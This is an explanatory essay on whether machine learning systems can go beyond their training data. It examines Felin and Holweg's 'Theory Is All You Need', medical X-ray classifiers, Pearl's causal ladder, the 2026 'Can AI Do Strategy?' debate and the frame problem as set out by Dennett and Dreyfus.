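# Whether machine learning systems can know or conceive anything beyond their data

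## What the claim says

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include programs that analyse medical scans and the large language models behind chatbots. People often claim that such systems know only what they have been exposed to, cannot go beyond that information, and cannot build the categories people use to frame a decision. These are separate claims, though they are usually stated as one, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

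A hospital case pulls the parts apart. Suppose that in 2019 a hospital runs a program that sorts chest X-rays into "tuberculosis", "pneumonia" and "normal". In December of that year the doctor Zhang Jixian began to treat a pneumonia of unknown cause, which turned out to be COVID-19. Vega (2021), in *From Hume to Wuhan*, asks what a program built before that month could do with such a patient. A conventional classifier gives each label a probability, and the probabilities must add up to one:

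$$P(\text{tuberculosis}) + P(\text{pneumonia}) + P(\text{normal}) = 1$$

The classifier assigns one of its listed labels to every scan, even one showing a disease that isn't on the list. It has no output for "I don't know".

The source claim is that everything this program has to go on came from the scans and labels of its training. The reach claim, a version of which the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg defend, is stronger. It holds that the program's outputs cannot go beyond those data, so it will get nothing right about a disease that is missing from them. The framing claim, which the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith has pressed, is that the program cannot form or revise the scheme of categories in which somebody posed the question. On this view, no number of scans will lead it to add "new coronavirus" to the list, or to question whether an X-ray is the right test.

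### Why the source claim does not settle the reach claim

The reach claim does not follow from the source claim. A system that learned everything from its data may still produce something the data does not contain. Image generators are a clear example, because the mathematics of one family of them is simple enough to follow completely.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to its training images. At each step, it needs a direction in which to change the noisy picture to make it more like a real one. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that the ideal direction can be calculated exactly for a finite set of images. It combines the directions towards all the training images, weighting each by the probability that the picture began as that image. As the picture gets closer to one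 image, that image's weight grows, so the process ends on a copy of it. The reach claim would therefore be true of a model that met its training objective perfectly.

Trained models mostly do something else because of their inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a model to one generalisation rather than others that fit the same data. These networks have two such assumptions built in: the output at a pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, and shifting the input shifts the output in the same way. As a result, each patch of the picture drifts towards its own training patch, which can come from any image and any position, and together the patches form a mosaic that matches no training image. Cutting a hundred images into 16 patches each would give 1,600 candidates for every position and so 1,600¹⁶ ways to fill the 16 positions, though the requirement that neighbouring patches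 agree would rule out most of them. Kamb and Ganguli computed such mosaics from formulas alone and compared them with the output of trained networks. On four sets of small images, their best model had a median r² (the share of variation that the theory accounts for) of 0.94 to 0.96.

So the source claim can be true while the outputs are new. Someone who believes the reach claim can reply that a mosaic is only recombination, and the same theory does explain why such generators, which cannot coordinate distant patches, draw the wrong number of limbs. That reply seems fair, but it changes the claim, because "beyond the data" now has to mean more than "not a copy". The meaning that matters for a hospital is a correct output on a kind of case the data did not contain, and experiments can test for that.

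### Reach without framing, and framing without reach

Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, ran an experiment close to the right one. They trained a network on 250,066 X-rays from Indian hospitals, labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". They removed all known tuberculosis cases, and the data contained no COVID-19 cases. They then scored the network by AUC, the chance that a random scan with the disease gets a higher score than a random scan without it; guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.95 and 0.97 on two tuberculosis datasets, and 0.68 and 0.65 on two COVID-19 datasets. Part of that gap arises because roughly a quarter to a third of the patients without COVID-19 had something else visibly wrong with their lungs, and many COVID-19 patients have normal X-rays.

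The reach claim fails for tuberculosis, at least, because the network could flag a tuberculous lung without having a category for tuberculosis. This doesn't weaken the framing claim, because it was people who had replaced the list of diseases with "normal or abnormal".

The choice of labels strongly affects what a model reports. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, trained X-ray models to report three diseases or "no disease" and found that they tended to report "no disease" when a patient had only unlisted diseases. The researchers then used signals from the network's second-to-last layer and 200 labelled studies to train a small add-on model to detect the unlisted diseases. The add-on scored an AUC of 0.870 with a network trained without examples of those diseases, against 0.875 with a network trained on all of them. The first network's signals contained most of the information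 needed to detect the unlisted diseases, but its outputs could not report them, and extracting that information required labels from people.

The framing claim can also fail on its own. A clustering program that groups unlabelled scans by similarity might well form a new category, one that no radiologist has named, while producing nothing about any scan outside the archive. *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* (2022) describes a more ambitious case, an X-ray system that detects a disease missing from its training data and opens a new class for it without retraining. The system's designers tested it on three coronaviruses that they had held back. They had also decided beforehand that any novelty would be a lung disease visible on an X-ray. A scheme of categories can be revised to different degrees, and this system revises its scheme only slightly, by adding to the list of diseases and leaving the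 rest unchanged.

### Where a system's information comes from

"Its data" needs the same care as "beyond". A neural network is a stack of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training means feeding in an example $x_i$, comparing the network's output $f_w(x_i)$ with the desired answer $y_i$, and adjusting the weights $w$ a little to shrink the error $\ell$, over and over:

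$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For the hospital program, $y_i$ is a radiologist's label, and for a language model it is the next piece of the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers pre-train a base model on billions or trillions of examples and then refine it in post-training. Post-training uses chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The reward may come from human raters or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. From this stage on, some of the training material consists of the system's own attempts, which were not in any existing archive.

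A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but the model can still receive new information. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) covers the best-known route, in which a language model learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Developers also connect models to databases and the web, so a model trained before a disease appeared can still receive a new case report on it. An agent, a model with tools that let it act, can run a search or a test and use the result.

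These routes have different effects. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating one small language model, Qwen3-8B, on three unrelated tasks in sequence. Rewriting only the model's instructions raised its score on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain was lost when the next task arrived. A method that changes the weights while keeping the model's outputs close to its earlier ones finished all three tasks at or above its starting scores. The paper treats agents separately because an agent's actions alter the environment and so help to set its next problem. One small model is thin evidence for anything general, but the results clearly show that a fact in the prompt behaves differently from a fact in the weights.

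Simulation blurs the boundary further. In *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*, Alsentzer, Li, Kobren and colleagues (2025) trained a system called SHEPHERD only on simulated patients and existing knowledge of how genes, symptoms and diseases connect. They tested it on 465 real patients with 299 diseases, most of which occurred in a single patient. It identified the correct gene for 40 per cent of the patients. SHEPHERD can suggest a diagnosis that no other patient has received, though it reasons over genes and symptoms that people catalogued.

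The claim is false of many current systems if "its data" means a fixed archive of past cases. If the phrase means everything a system has ever taken in, the claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't limit the system much, because whatever the system looks up or measures tomorrow will also count as its data.

### Out of distribution, and outside the frame

The training distribution is the range of cases a system's training examples come from, and how often each kind occurs. A case is out of distribution when it is unlike those the training distribution would produce. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations a reasoner uses to divide up the world. For the hospital program, it is X-ray images and three conditions. A problem's frame is the ontology, variables and goals that people take as given when they pose it. The hospital program's frame includes the decisions to work from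 X-rays and to produce a label.

Whether a scan resembles the training data is a separate question from whether the system's ontology includes the correct diagnosis. A tuberculosis scan from an unfamiliar machine may be far out of distribution even though tuberculosis is one of the available labels. Vega notes that the signs of COVID-19 on a chest image overlap with those of other viral infections, so a COVID-19 scan can look ordinary even when the ontology has no category for the disease.

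### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction derives conclusions that the premises guarantee. If a positive culture of the tuberculosis bacterium suffices for the diagnosis, and this patient's culture is positive, then the patient has tuberculosis, whatever the X-ray looks like. Induction draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. If past scans with this shadow came from pneumonia patients, the next one probably does too. The conclusion can be wrong however many cases support it, because induction assumes that new cases will resemble old ones, an assumption the philosopher David Hume examined in 1739. Training a classifier is induction in this sense.

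Abduction is reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Scans of the first COVID-19 patients showed changes unlike any known viral pneumonia. A new virus would explain them, and genetic sequencing later confirmed that hypothesis. Abduction here led to a cause that was not on any existing list, which is why arguments about the framing claim so often turn into arguments about abduction. But abduction doesn't always require a new category, as when a doctor explains a fever and a cough by pneumonia.

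### What an error bar leaves out

Suppose the program reports a 70 per cent probability of pneumonia. Some of the remaining uncertainty may be aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance variation. If 70 in 100 patients whose X-rays look like this have pneumonia, a million more X-rays would not change that. Some may be epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. If the archive holds few scans of children, for example, adding more would make the estimate more precise. The standard introduction to this distinction is *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). The line between the two can shift because, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out, what counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. Patients who look identical on an X-ray, for example, may look different on a CT scan.

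Ontological uncertainty is doubt about whether the frame suits the problem. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a paper on automated driving, illustrates it with a universe that the modeller assumes contains two planets, an assumption consistent with all past observations. Better measurements will determine the two orbits more precisely, but the error on either orbit does not reflect the possibility that the universe contains something the model omits. The paper's rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness, though the boundary between them is blurred.

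In practice, the usual measures of uncertainty cover only what is inside the frame. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that contrasts physicists' usage with that of machine learning researchers, "epistemic uncertainty" in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the trained model's parameters. That uncertainty could be small for a COVID-19 scan that the program labels "pneumonia". Fauriat (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an article whose prose was, as its author discloses, generated by a language model. The claim is that whatever the frame omits never widens the error bars, because it does not appear in the analysis at all. This is often true of reported error bars, but it seems too strong as a claim about everything inside a network, given that Shi and colleagues recovered traces of unlisted diseases.

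### Which "cannot"

"Cannot" may mean impossible for any machine, impossible for systems trained in the way described above, or not yet done. Claims of the last kind go out of date, since a single well-documented success can refute them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform, based on evidence published before December 2025. They include running multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight. Failure at a task is weak evidence about next year's systems. According to the same report, leading systems three years earlier could not reliably pass professional exams in law and medicine.

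Showing that no machine could ever know or conceive anything beyond its data requires an argument from principle, and such arguments tend to apply to more than machines. Fauriat derives the limit from the fact that every reasoner works from a finite description of its situation, which is as true of doctors as it is of machines.

The middle reading is at issue here, because it is the one that is supposed to follow from facts about training. Much then depends on what "trained this way" covers. The hospital program cannot answer "I don't know", but that limit comes from its design. Vega suggests a separate detector for each disease, and those detectors can all come back negative. It is much harder to say whether a comparable limit applies to a language model that has learned from its own attempts, can search the literature and can request another test, and the failures of fixed-label classifiers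 do not settle that question.

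## The view that machines cannot go beyond their data

Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), published in the management journal *Strategy Science*, is one of the most detailed defences of the claim that machines cannot go beyond their data. Felin and Holweg oppose the idea that AI could take over decisions under uncertainty, such as which company to found or which theory to pursue. They argue that a language model's outputs depend on past text, and that in the model, how often a claim appears serves as a proxy for its truth. They think new knowledge begins when someone believes something the evidence does not yet support, so a system that only follows its data will not produce any.

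### Past text, and frequency in place of truth

A language model writes by drawing each next word from the probabilities it learned in training. Felin and Holweg see this as a general form of translation, which restates the same thing in different words. They accept that the sentences are often new, and they think calling the models "stochastic parrots" underrates them. But they deny that the content can be new, except by chance. A model can write any number of good encyclopedia articles on a topic, but a specialist is unlikely to learn anything from them.

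Felin and Holweg contrast this with how children learn to speak. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years, while a model from early 2024 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Yet children produce sentences unlike any they have heard. Felin and Holweg take this as a sign that people can form theories, which lets them go beyond what they have experienced.

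Felin and Holweg's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about a language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything people had written by then. They expect that, if asked whether the Earth moves round the Sun, the model would call the idea delusional. Copernicus's book might be in the training text, but the many works that followed Aristotle and Ptolemy would swamp it. The text would also include the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe, and the model would be more likely to endorse that than Galileo's view. It could not run an experiment to find out which of the two was right.

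The thought experiment is less damaging to machines than it looks, because it distinguishes the model from Galileo but not machines from people in general. The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI*, a sympathetic commentary, compares the imagined verdict with the phrase "foolish and absurd in philosophy" and jokes that the Inquisition tried Galileo because its AIs recommended it. But the Inquisition consisted of people, many of them learned, who reached the same verdict from much the same books.

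The claim about frequency also needs qualifying, because a language model estimates the probability of the next word given the words before it, so the frequencies that matter depend on the context. After the opening pages of a Copernican treatise, the likely continuation is more Copernican astronomy, however many geocentric books the archive holds. But next-word training does not favor that continuation for being true. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check can favor true answers in some fields, because the reward doesn't depend on how often anybody has written the answer down. No such check existed for the motion of the Earth in 1633, and none exists for most business decisions today.

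### Belief ahead of the evidence

On a common view of rationality, people should hold each belief as strongly as the evidence supports it. Felin and Holweg argue that this rule cannot explain discovery. They say discovery depends on data–belief asymmetry, where someone holds a belief that goes beyond or contradicts the available evidence, and the belief leads them to look for new evidence.

Powered flight is their main example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird above 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people could not fly either. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted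 with the belief that flight is possible".

The brothers turned this belief into a causal theory by breaking flight into lift, propulsion and steering. For lift, they needed a wing that could carry the machine's weight. They obtained records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and found that Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift. They then built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes at different angles. They also studied how birds position their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at birds' weight. Felin and Holweg take this to show that a theory determines which data are worth having, and that formulating the right problem is a higher form of intelligence than solving one set by someone else.

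Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. Yet they fault the 1633 model for being unable to distinguish Galileo's belief from Brahe's, which a human reader could not have done from conviction alone either. Plenty of people had believed in flight and failed, and measurements were a large part of what set the Wrights apart. Their belief explains why they built a wind tunnel, but they learned which wings worked from the tests they ran in it.

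In a 2025 column, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and the management scholar Mari Sako call this ability "counter-to-data" reasoning. People can disagree about what existing data mean, and they can run experiments to produce new data. The founders of Airbnb, for example, proposed that travellers should stay in strangers' homes. Investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea, and no data suggested that it would work. The founders reasoned that it could work if a platform matched guests with hosts and gave them reasons to trust each other, such as ratings, and they set out to test this.

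Airbnb shows that founders can succeed by ignoring the data, but not how often they do, since those who ignore it and fail rarely become case studies. Felin and Sako cite better evidence from Bonelli's study of venture capital investors. Investors who used machine learning and predictive analytics leaned towards start-ups that resembled past successes, and these start-ups were less innovative and less likely to become major successes. This is a real drawback of predicting from past cases, though the study covers only particular tools used by particular investors. The column also cites letter puzzles and the ARC tests, on which models up to December 2024 did badly, but such evidence quickly goes out of date.

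### Why a function of the inputs can still be new

Felin and Sako write that AI must always look backwards because its "outputs are a function of inputs". The premise is true. If $D$ is the training data, $b$ the learner's inductive bias, $x$ the prompt and $r$ any random choices, then

$$\text{output} = f(D, b, x, r)$$

The image generators' mosaics were functions of their inputs and still new. Two simpler programs show that such an output can also be correct.

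Suppose a stone falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 metres in two and 44.1 metres in three. A program that fits the curve $d = ct^2$ to these points finds $c = 4.9$ and predicts a fall of 78.4 metres after four seconds. That is correct if air resistance is negligible, although nobody measured anything at four seconds. A program that fits a straight line to the same points predicts about 62 metres. Both predictions are functions of the inputs and go beyond them, but only the first is right, because only the first program has an inductive bias that suits falling stones.

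Felin and Holweg could reply that a person chose the curve. They say something similar about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. In their view, it sped up research, but human scientists supplied the hypotheses. This is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but in making it they would concede that the output can be new and correct, which contradicts the reach claim.

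The other program derives theorems. It starts with the axioms of arithmetic and the rules of inference, and writes out every proof in order of length. Eventually it prints a proof that there is no largest prime number, a theorem that isn't among the axioms. The theorem was already in the axioms in the sense that it follows from them, but that is true of every theorem in mathematics, and mathematicians still learn from proofs. In practice, though, nearly everything the program prints is worthless, and it has no way to pick out the theorems that matter.

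The same problem suggests a better version of Felin and Holweg's argument. They hold that a model cannot go beyond the possible combinations of the words in its training data. That rules out very little, because the Wrights' notebooks also consisted of familiar words and numbers in new combinations. If there is a limit, it must be in which combinations a model selects and on what basis.

Felin and Holweg are inconsistent about how firm the limit is. In a footnote, they say they are discussing AI in its past and current state, and that future systems might replicate the forms of reasoning they treat as human. Elsewhere they call the limits structural and write that a language model "inherently" cannot go beyond its inputs. The footnote limits their claim to the models of 2024. The stronger claim needs an argument from principle, and the best candidate comes from the study of causation.

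### The ladder of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl places questions on three rungs of what he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest rung, seeing, concerns how likely $y$ is when we observe $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$. The next, doing, concerns how likely $y$ is if somebody brings $x$ about, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. The highest, imagining, concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates the upper two rungs with the questions of whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache (doing) and whether it was the aspirin that cured it (imagining). The ladder is relevant here because, according to the survey, answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one.

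A small example shows why. In a factory, an alarm and a fault always occur together, on half of all days. Perhaps the alarm causes the fault, because the siren overloads a circuit. Perhaps the fault sets off the alarm. Let $A$ and $F$ equal 1 when the alarm and the fault occur, and let $U$ be the toss of a fair coin. The two possibilities are then:

$$\text{alarm causes fault:}\quad A = U,\; F = A$$

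$$\text{fault causes alarm:}\quad F = U,\; A = F$$

Either way, the records show both events on half the days and neither on the other half. A silent alarm also means no fault, so $P(F=1 \mid A=0) = 0$ in both cases. The difference appears only when somebody switches the alarm off:

$$\text{alarm causes fault:}\quad P(F=1 \mid do(A=0)) = 0$$

$$\text{fault causes alarm:}\quad P(F=1 \mid do(A=0)) = 0.5$$

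The two produce identical records, so no amount of observation can distinguish them, and neither can a larger model.

Experiments can leave questions open as well. Suppose that half of all headaches pass within an hour, whether or not people take an aspirin. The aspirin may do nothing, or it may cure every headache that would have lasted and prolong every headache that would have passed. A trial that assigns aspirin at random gives the same result in both cases. Yet someone who took an aspirin and recovered within the hour would have done so without it in the first case, but not in the second.

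According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data leave questions about doing and imagining undetermined. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws from such results the conclusion that Felin and Holweg need. It argues that nearly all current language models learn only from observational data, so they provably cannot get past the lowest rung, and any causal reasoning they seem to do must come from regularities in their training text. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) similarly describes a model's knowledge as a function of its training distribution and denies that the model can reason from first principles about a situation no text describes.

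The mathematics is sound, but the limit isn't specific to machines. An engineer who had only the factory's records and didn't know how alarms work would face the same limit. The theorem would apply to language models in particular only if their data were like those records, and text is often quite different.

### When the text reports experiments

Pearl changed his mind about this. He had described AI programs as stuck at the level of observation, but in an interview with Amstat News (2023) he said that the restriction no longer holds, because text may contain information from the higher rungs. Suppose the factory's maintenance log records that an engineer disconnected the alarm for a month and that faults still occurred on half the days. A language model learns to predict this sentence like any other text, but the sentence contains the result of an experiment, which settles whether the alarm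 causes the faults or the faults cause the alarm.

The 2026 argument for a provable limit does not account for this difference. A model's training is observational with respect to words, since its data only record which words people wrote. But those words may report the results of experiments, as they often do in scientific papers. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* itself limits the impossibility to systems without supplementary causal knowledge, and written text contains a good deal of that knowledge.

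However, records of what people did are weaker evidence than reports of experiments. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that data can carry causal information when they record what people knew, what they did and what happened next. Such records can carry causal information, but they don't always. If the factory's engineers switched the alarm off only on days when they had already found the machine in good order, a log with no faults on those days would prove nothing about the alarm. Hospital records often have this problem. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, more of the treated patients may die even though the drug helps, and a program trained on those records alone cannot determine whether the drug helps.

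A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the model merely repeats what it has read. Zečević et al., in *Causal Parrots*, conjecture that when language models answer causal questions correctly, their training text already stated the answers as facts. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023, generated correct causal arguments with high probability across a wide range of tasks. That result doesn't refute the conjecture, because a model that only repeats its training text would also pass any test whose answers are in that text. A decisive test would need to use a causal system that nobody has written about and include the results of a few experiments on it in the prompt.

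### Systems that run the experiment themselves

Rosco Hunter responded to Felin and Holweg's preprint in April 2024, the month they posted it. In *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, he argues that the instructions given to a language model act a little like a personality, so a model told to play a contrarian will express beliefs that go beyond the evidence. He asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and it said no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist who looks for theories of unexpected phenomena, it suggested that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles.

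Hunter's exchange shows that a model can state a belief without evidence, but this is easy to do. The belief that a table is conscious seems much more like Brahe's astrology than the Wrights' idea of flight. Felin and Holweg also measure belief by a person's readiness to act on it, and nothing in the exchange put the new belief to use.

Hunter's better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that can learn to predict the next suitable word might also learn to predict the next suitable action. It could then propose a causal hypothesis and test it. Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model which cannot act on its environment cannot generate new knowledge about it. This seems to concede too much, because Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits from observations that Brahe had already made. But it rightly focuses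 the disagreement on whether a system can act.

In the factory, a program that controlled the alarm could switch it off for ten days and count the faults. If the fault causes the alarm, and each day is independent of the last, the probability of ten days without a fault is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Ten days without a fault would therefore be strong evidence that the alarm causes the fault. The program doesn't need to believe anything against the evidence to try this, since both hypotheses fit the records equally well and the test takes little effort. The Wrights' position was harder, because their experiments took years of work and most of the evidence weighed against starting them.

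Much of the ladder argument therefore survives, but how far it limits a machine or a person depends on the evidence and assumptions available to them. With only passive records and no causal assumptions, neither can answer most questions about what an action would do. If they can read reports of experiments, they can answer the questions those experiments settle, and if they can run their own, they can investigate some of the rest.

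In a shorter reply, the education writer Stephen Downes calls Felin and Holweg's argument popular but ineffective, because it works only until language models start producing theories, which he thinks they can do. He gives no example of such a theory, so his post is more a prediction than a refutation. It does make clear that a theory from a model would count against Felin and Holweg if it turned out to be right.

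### The 2026 debate about strategy

In August 2025 seven scholars debated this question at a conference in Utah, with Todd Zenger as moderator. *Strategy Science* published their essays the following March as *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues 2026). Strategy here means a firm's choice of what to do now to create value later, so it is a fair test of reasoning about situations that have not yet occurred.

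Felin answered no, arguing that AI is backward-looking "by construction", that it learns what works on average when a firm needs what works for that firm alone, and that it recombines old elements by correlation. He added that vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, support the 1633 thought experiment, but his essay cites no test results from them. His point about recombination is more persuasive and goes further than the 2024 article. There are astronomically many possible combinations, most of them useless, and Felin argued that people find a particular one worth trying because a theory makes it stand out. He said AI systems have no equivalent.

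Felipe Csaszar argued that AI systems could go beyond their data, provided that scholars make strategy verifiable. He pointed out that people also learn only from past experience, and that AI systems could get beyond it by searching huge numbers of options, having several models criticise each other's plans, or combining language models with other kinds of model. Such systems need a measure of how well they have done, which strategy mostly lacks. He cited a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from a language model higher, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. Felin would give average ratings little weight, because he cites evidence that the start-ups that succeed are the ones judges disagree about. Neither finding shows how companies based on the model's plans would have fared.

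Karim Lakhani also rejected the charge that AI can only look backwards. He argued that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research. He granted that the criticism of AI's causal reasoning is "technically correct" but thought it used the wrong comparison, since executives rarely reason rigorously about causes and experts make many mistakes. In his field research, consultants who used GPT-4 did 40 per cent better on tasks within its abilities and 20 per cent worse on tasks outside them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so AI's limits will have changed, but users who cannot tell which tasks fall outside them still face the same risk.

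Jessica Hullman took a position between these. She thought AI could speed up many steps of strategic planning, but she cited several studies in which language models' ideas were less novel than people's. Further training can improve a model's judgement when there are right answers to train on, but it isn't clear what those answers would be for a decision that is meant to be innovative. This is the missing signal Csaszar described, though Hullman was less hopeful that anybody would supply it.

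James Evans was more concerned with how people use these systems. Felin and Holweg had argued in 2024 that models only repeat words, citing as evidence that models trained on their own outputs lose variety and eventually stop making sense. Evans concluded only that such systems need a steady supply of fresh data. He also argued that a model should show its users competing views, because people tend to accept a single confident recommendation without much thought. Aaron Chatterji, who was then chief economist of OpenAI but wrote as a professor at Duke University, expected AI to complement strategists. He wrote that the tools in common use lacked much of the context that a strategist has, and that a person would still have to answer for the result.

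Sako's objection is the hardest to answer with more data or experiments. Csaszar's systems would search, model and combine judgements, and Sako asked what problem they would be solving. She accepted that AI might suggest problems, but held that people must choose among them. On her view, a program with a wind tunnel could test wings for lift, and might well do it faster than the Wrights did, once somebody had seen that lift was one of the problems to solve.

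## The view that machines do not frame the world for themselves

Sako's question about who picks the problem is related to an older one in AI research. Before a system can reason about a situation, something has to settle which objects, properties and facts the reasoning will include. Since the 1960s, critics have made the framing claim, which is that people can do this and machines can't. Some of their arguments are about what machines can do, so a machine's success counts against them. Others are about whether a machine has a body or anything to lose, and test scores don't bear directly on those.

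### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, when many AI programs stored their knowledge as logical formulas and deduced what would follow from an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with one formula for painting an object and one for moving it:

$$\text{Colour}(x, c)\ \text{ holds after }\ \text{Paint}(x, c)$$

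$$\text{Position}(x, p)\ \text{ holds after }\ \text{Move}(x, p)$$

Suppose somebody paints a red chair blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the chair in the garden is blue. The formulas prove only that the chair is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving a chair changes its colour. The programmer can add one formula stating that moving an object does not change its colour, and another stating that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs almost $M \times N$ of these extra formulas, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

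The natural remedy is a general rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because it has endless exceptions (moving the chair into a vat of paint does change its colour), and in classical logic adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Logicians therefore developed systems in which it can. According to the encyclopedia, they have more or less solved the technical problem.

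In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a much larger problem lay behind the frame problem in logic. He imagined a robot, R1, that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but does not deduce that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working out how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It is still going through thousands of irrelevant implications when its bomb explodes.

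R2D1 fails because it has to examine a fact to find out that the fact doesn't matter. People somehow avoid this. Dennett describes making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight. He has to know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. He doesn't run through these facts, yet he would change his plan at once if told the turkey was poisoned. Dennett doesn't explain how people do this, and he calls the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI".

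What counts as relevant also depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the spot where the cup stood is now bare. A programmer could write rules about which facts matter in each context. But the robot would then have to recognise the context, and it could do so only from features that matter in some wider context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

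Even the rule that actions leave most things unchanged depends on the choice of categories. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle, because each one stops being a fridgeon. Nobody would record that as a change, but logic allows it. The rule works only after someone has chosen a sensible ontology, and programmers made that choice for the logical programs.

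### Dreyfus and the background

Dreyfus had been attacking AI research since 1964, when he wrote "Alchemy and artificial intelligence" for the RAND Corporation. According to Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, he argued that intelligent behaviour needs common-sense knowledge that nobody can program, because much of it doesn't consist of facts. People grow up in bodies and among other people, and the skills and habits they pick up make some things stand out as important. Someone who comes into a kitchen to make tea sees a kettle to fill, without taking an inventory of the room. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains that Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. If he was right, adding facts to a program cannot help, because it would need that background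 to determine when each new fact applies.

Martin and Williams point out in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* that Dreyfus died in 2017, before ChatGPT and similar tools came into wide use. Language models are now the best objection to his view. They have no bodies, and nobody wrote them rules about relevance, yet much of their output fits what is relevant in everyday situations. They also avoid R2D1's failure, because they don't store facts as separate sentences to check one at a time. For a model of a given size, the computation needed to produce the next word doesn't grow with the number of facts in the training text.

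Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure this ability. Oka asked each model to act as a guide in a city and gave it ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa in flower. The model had to say which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to catch a train to a museum. Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models, with a maximum score of 60. Several commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored consistently high, while results for small open models varied. The evidence is modest because Oka devised the scoring criteria alone and the prompt reduced the city to ten facts, whereas R1D1's trouble came from facts that nobody had picked out for it.

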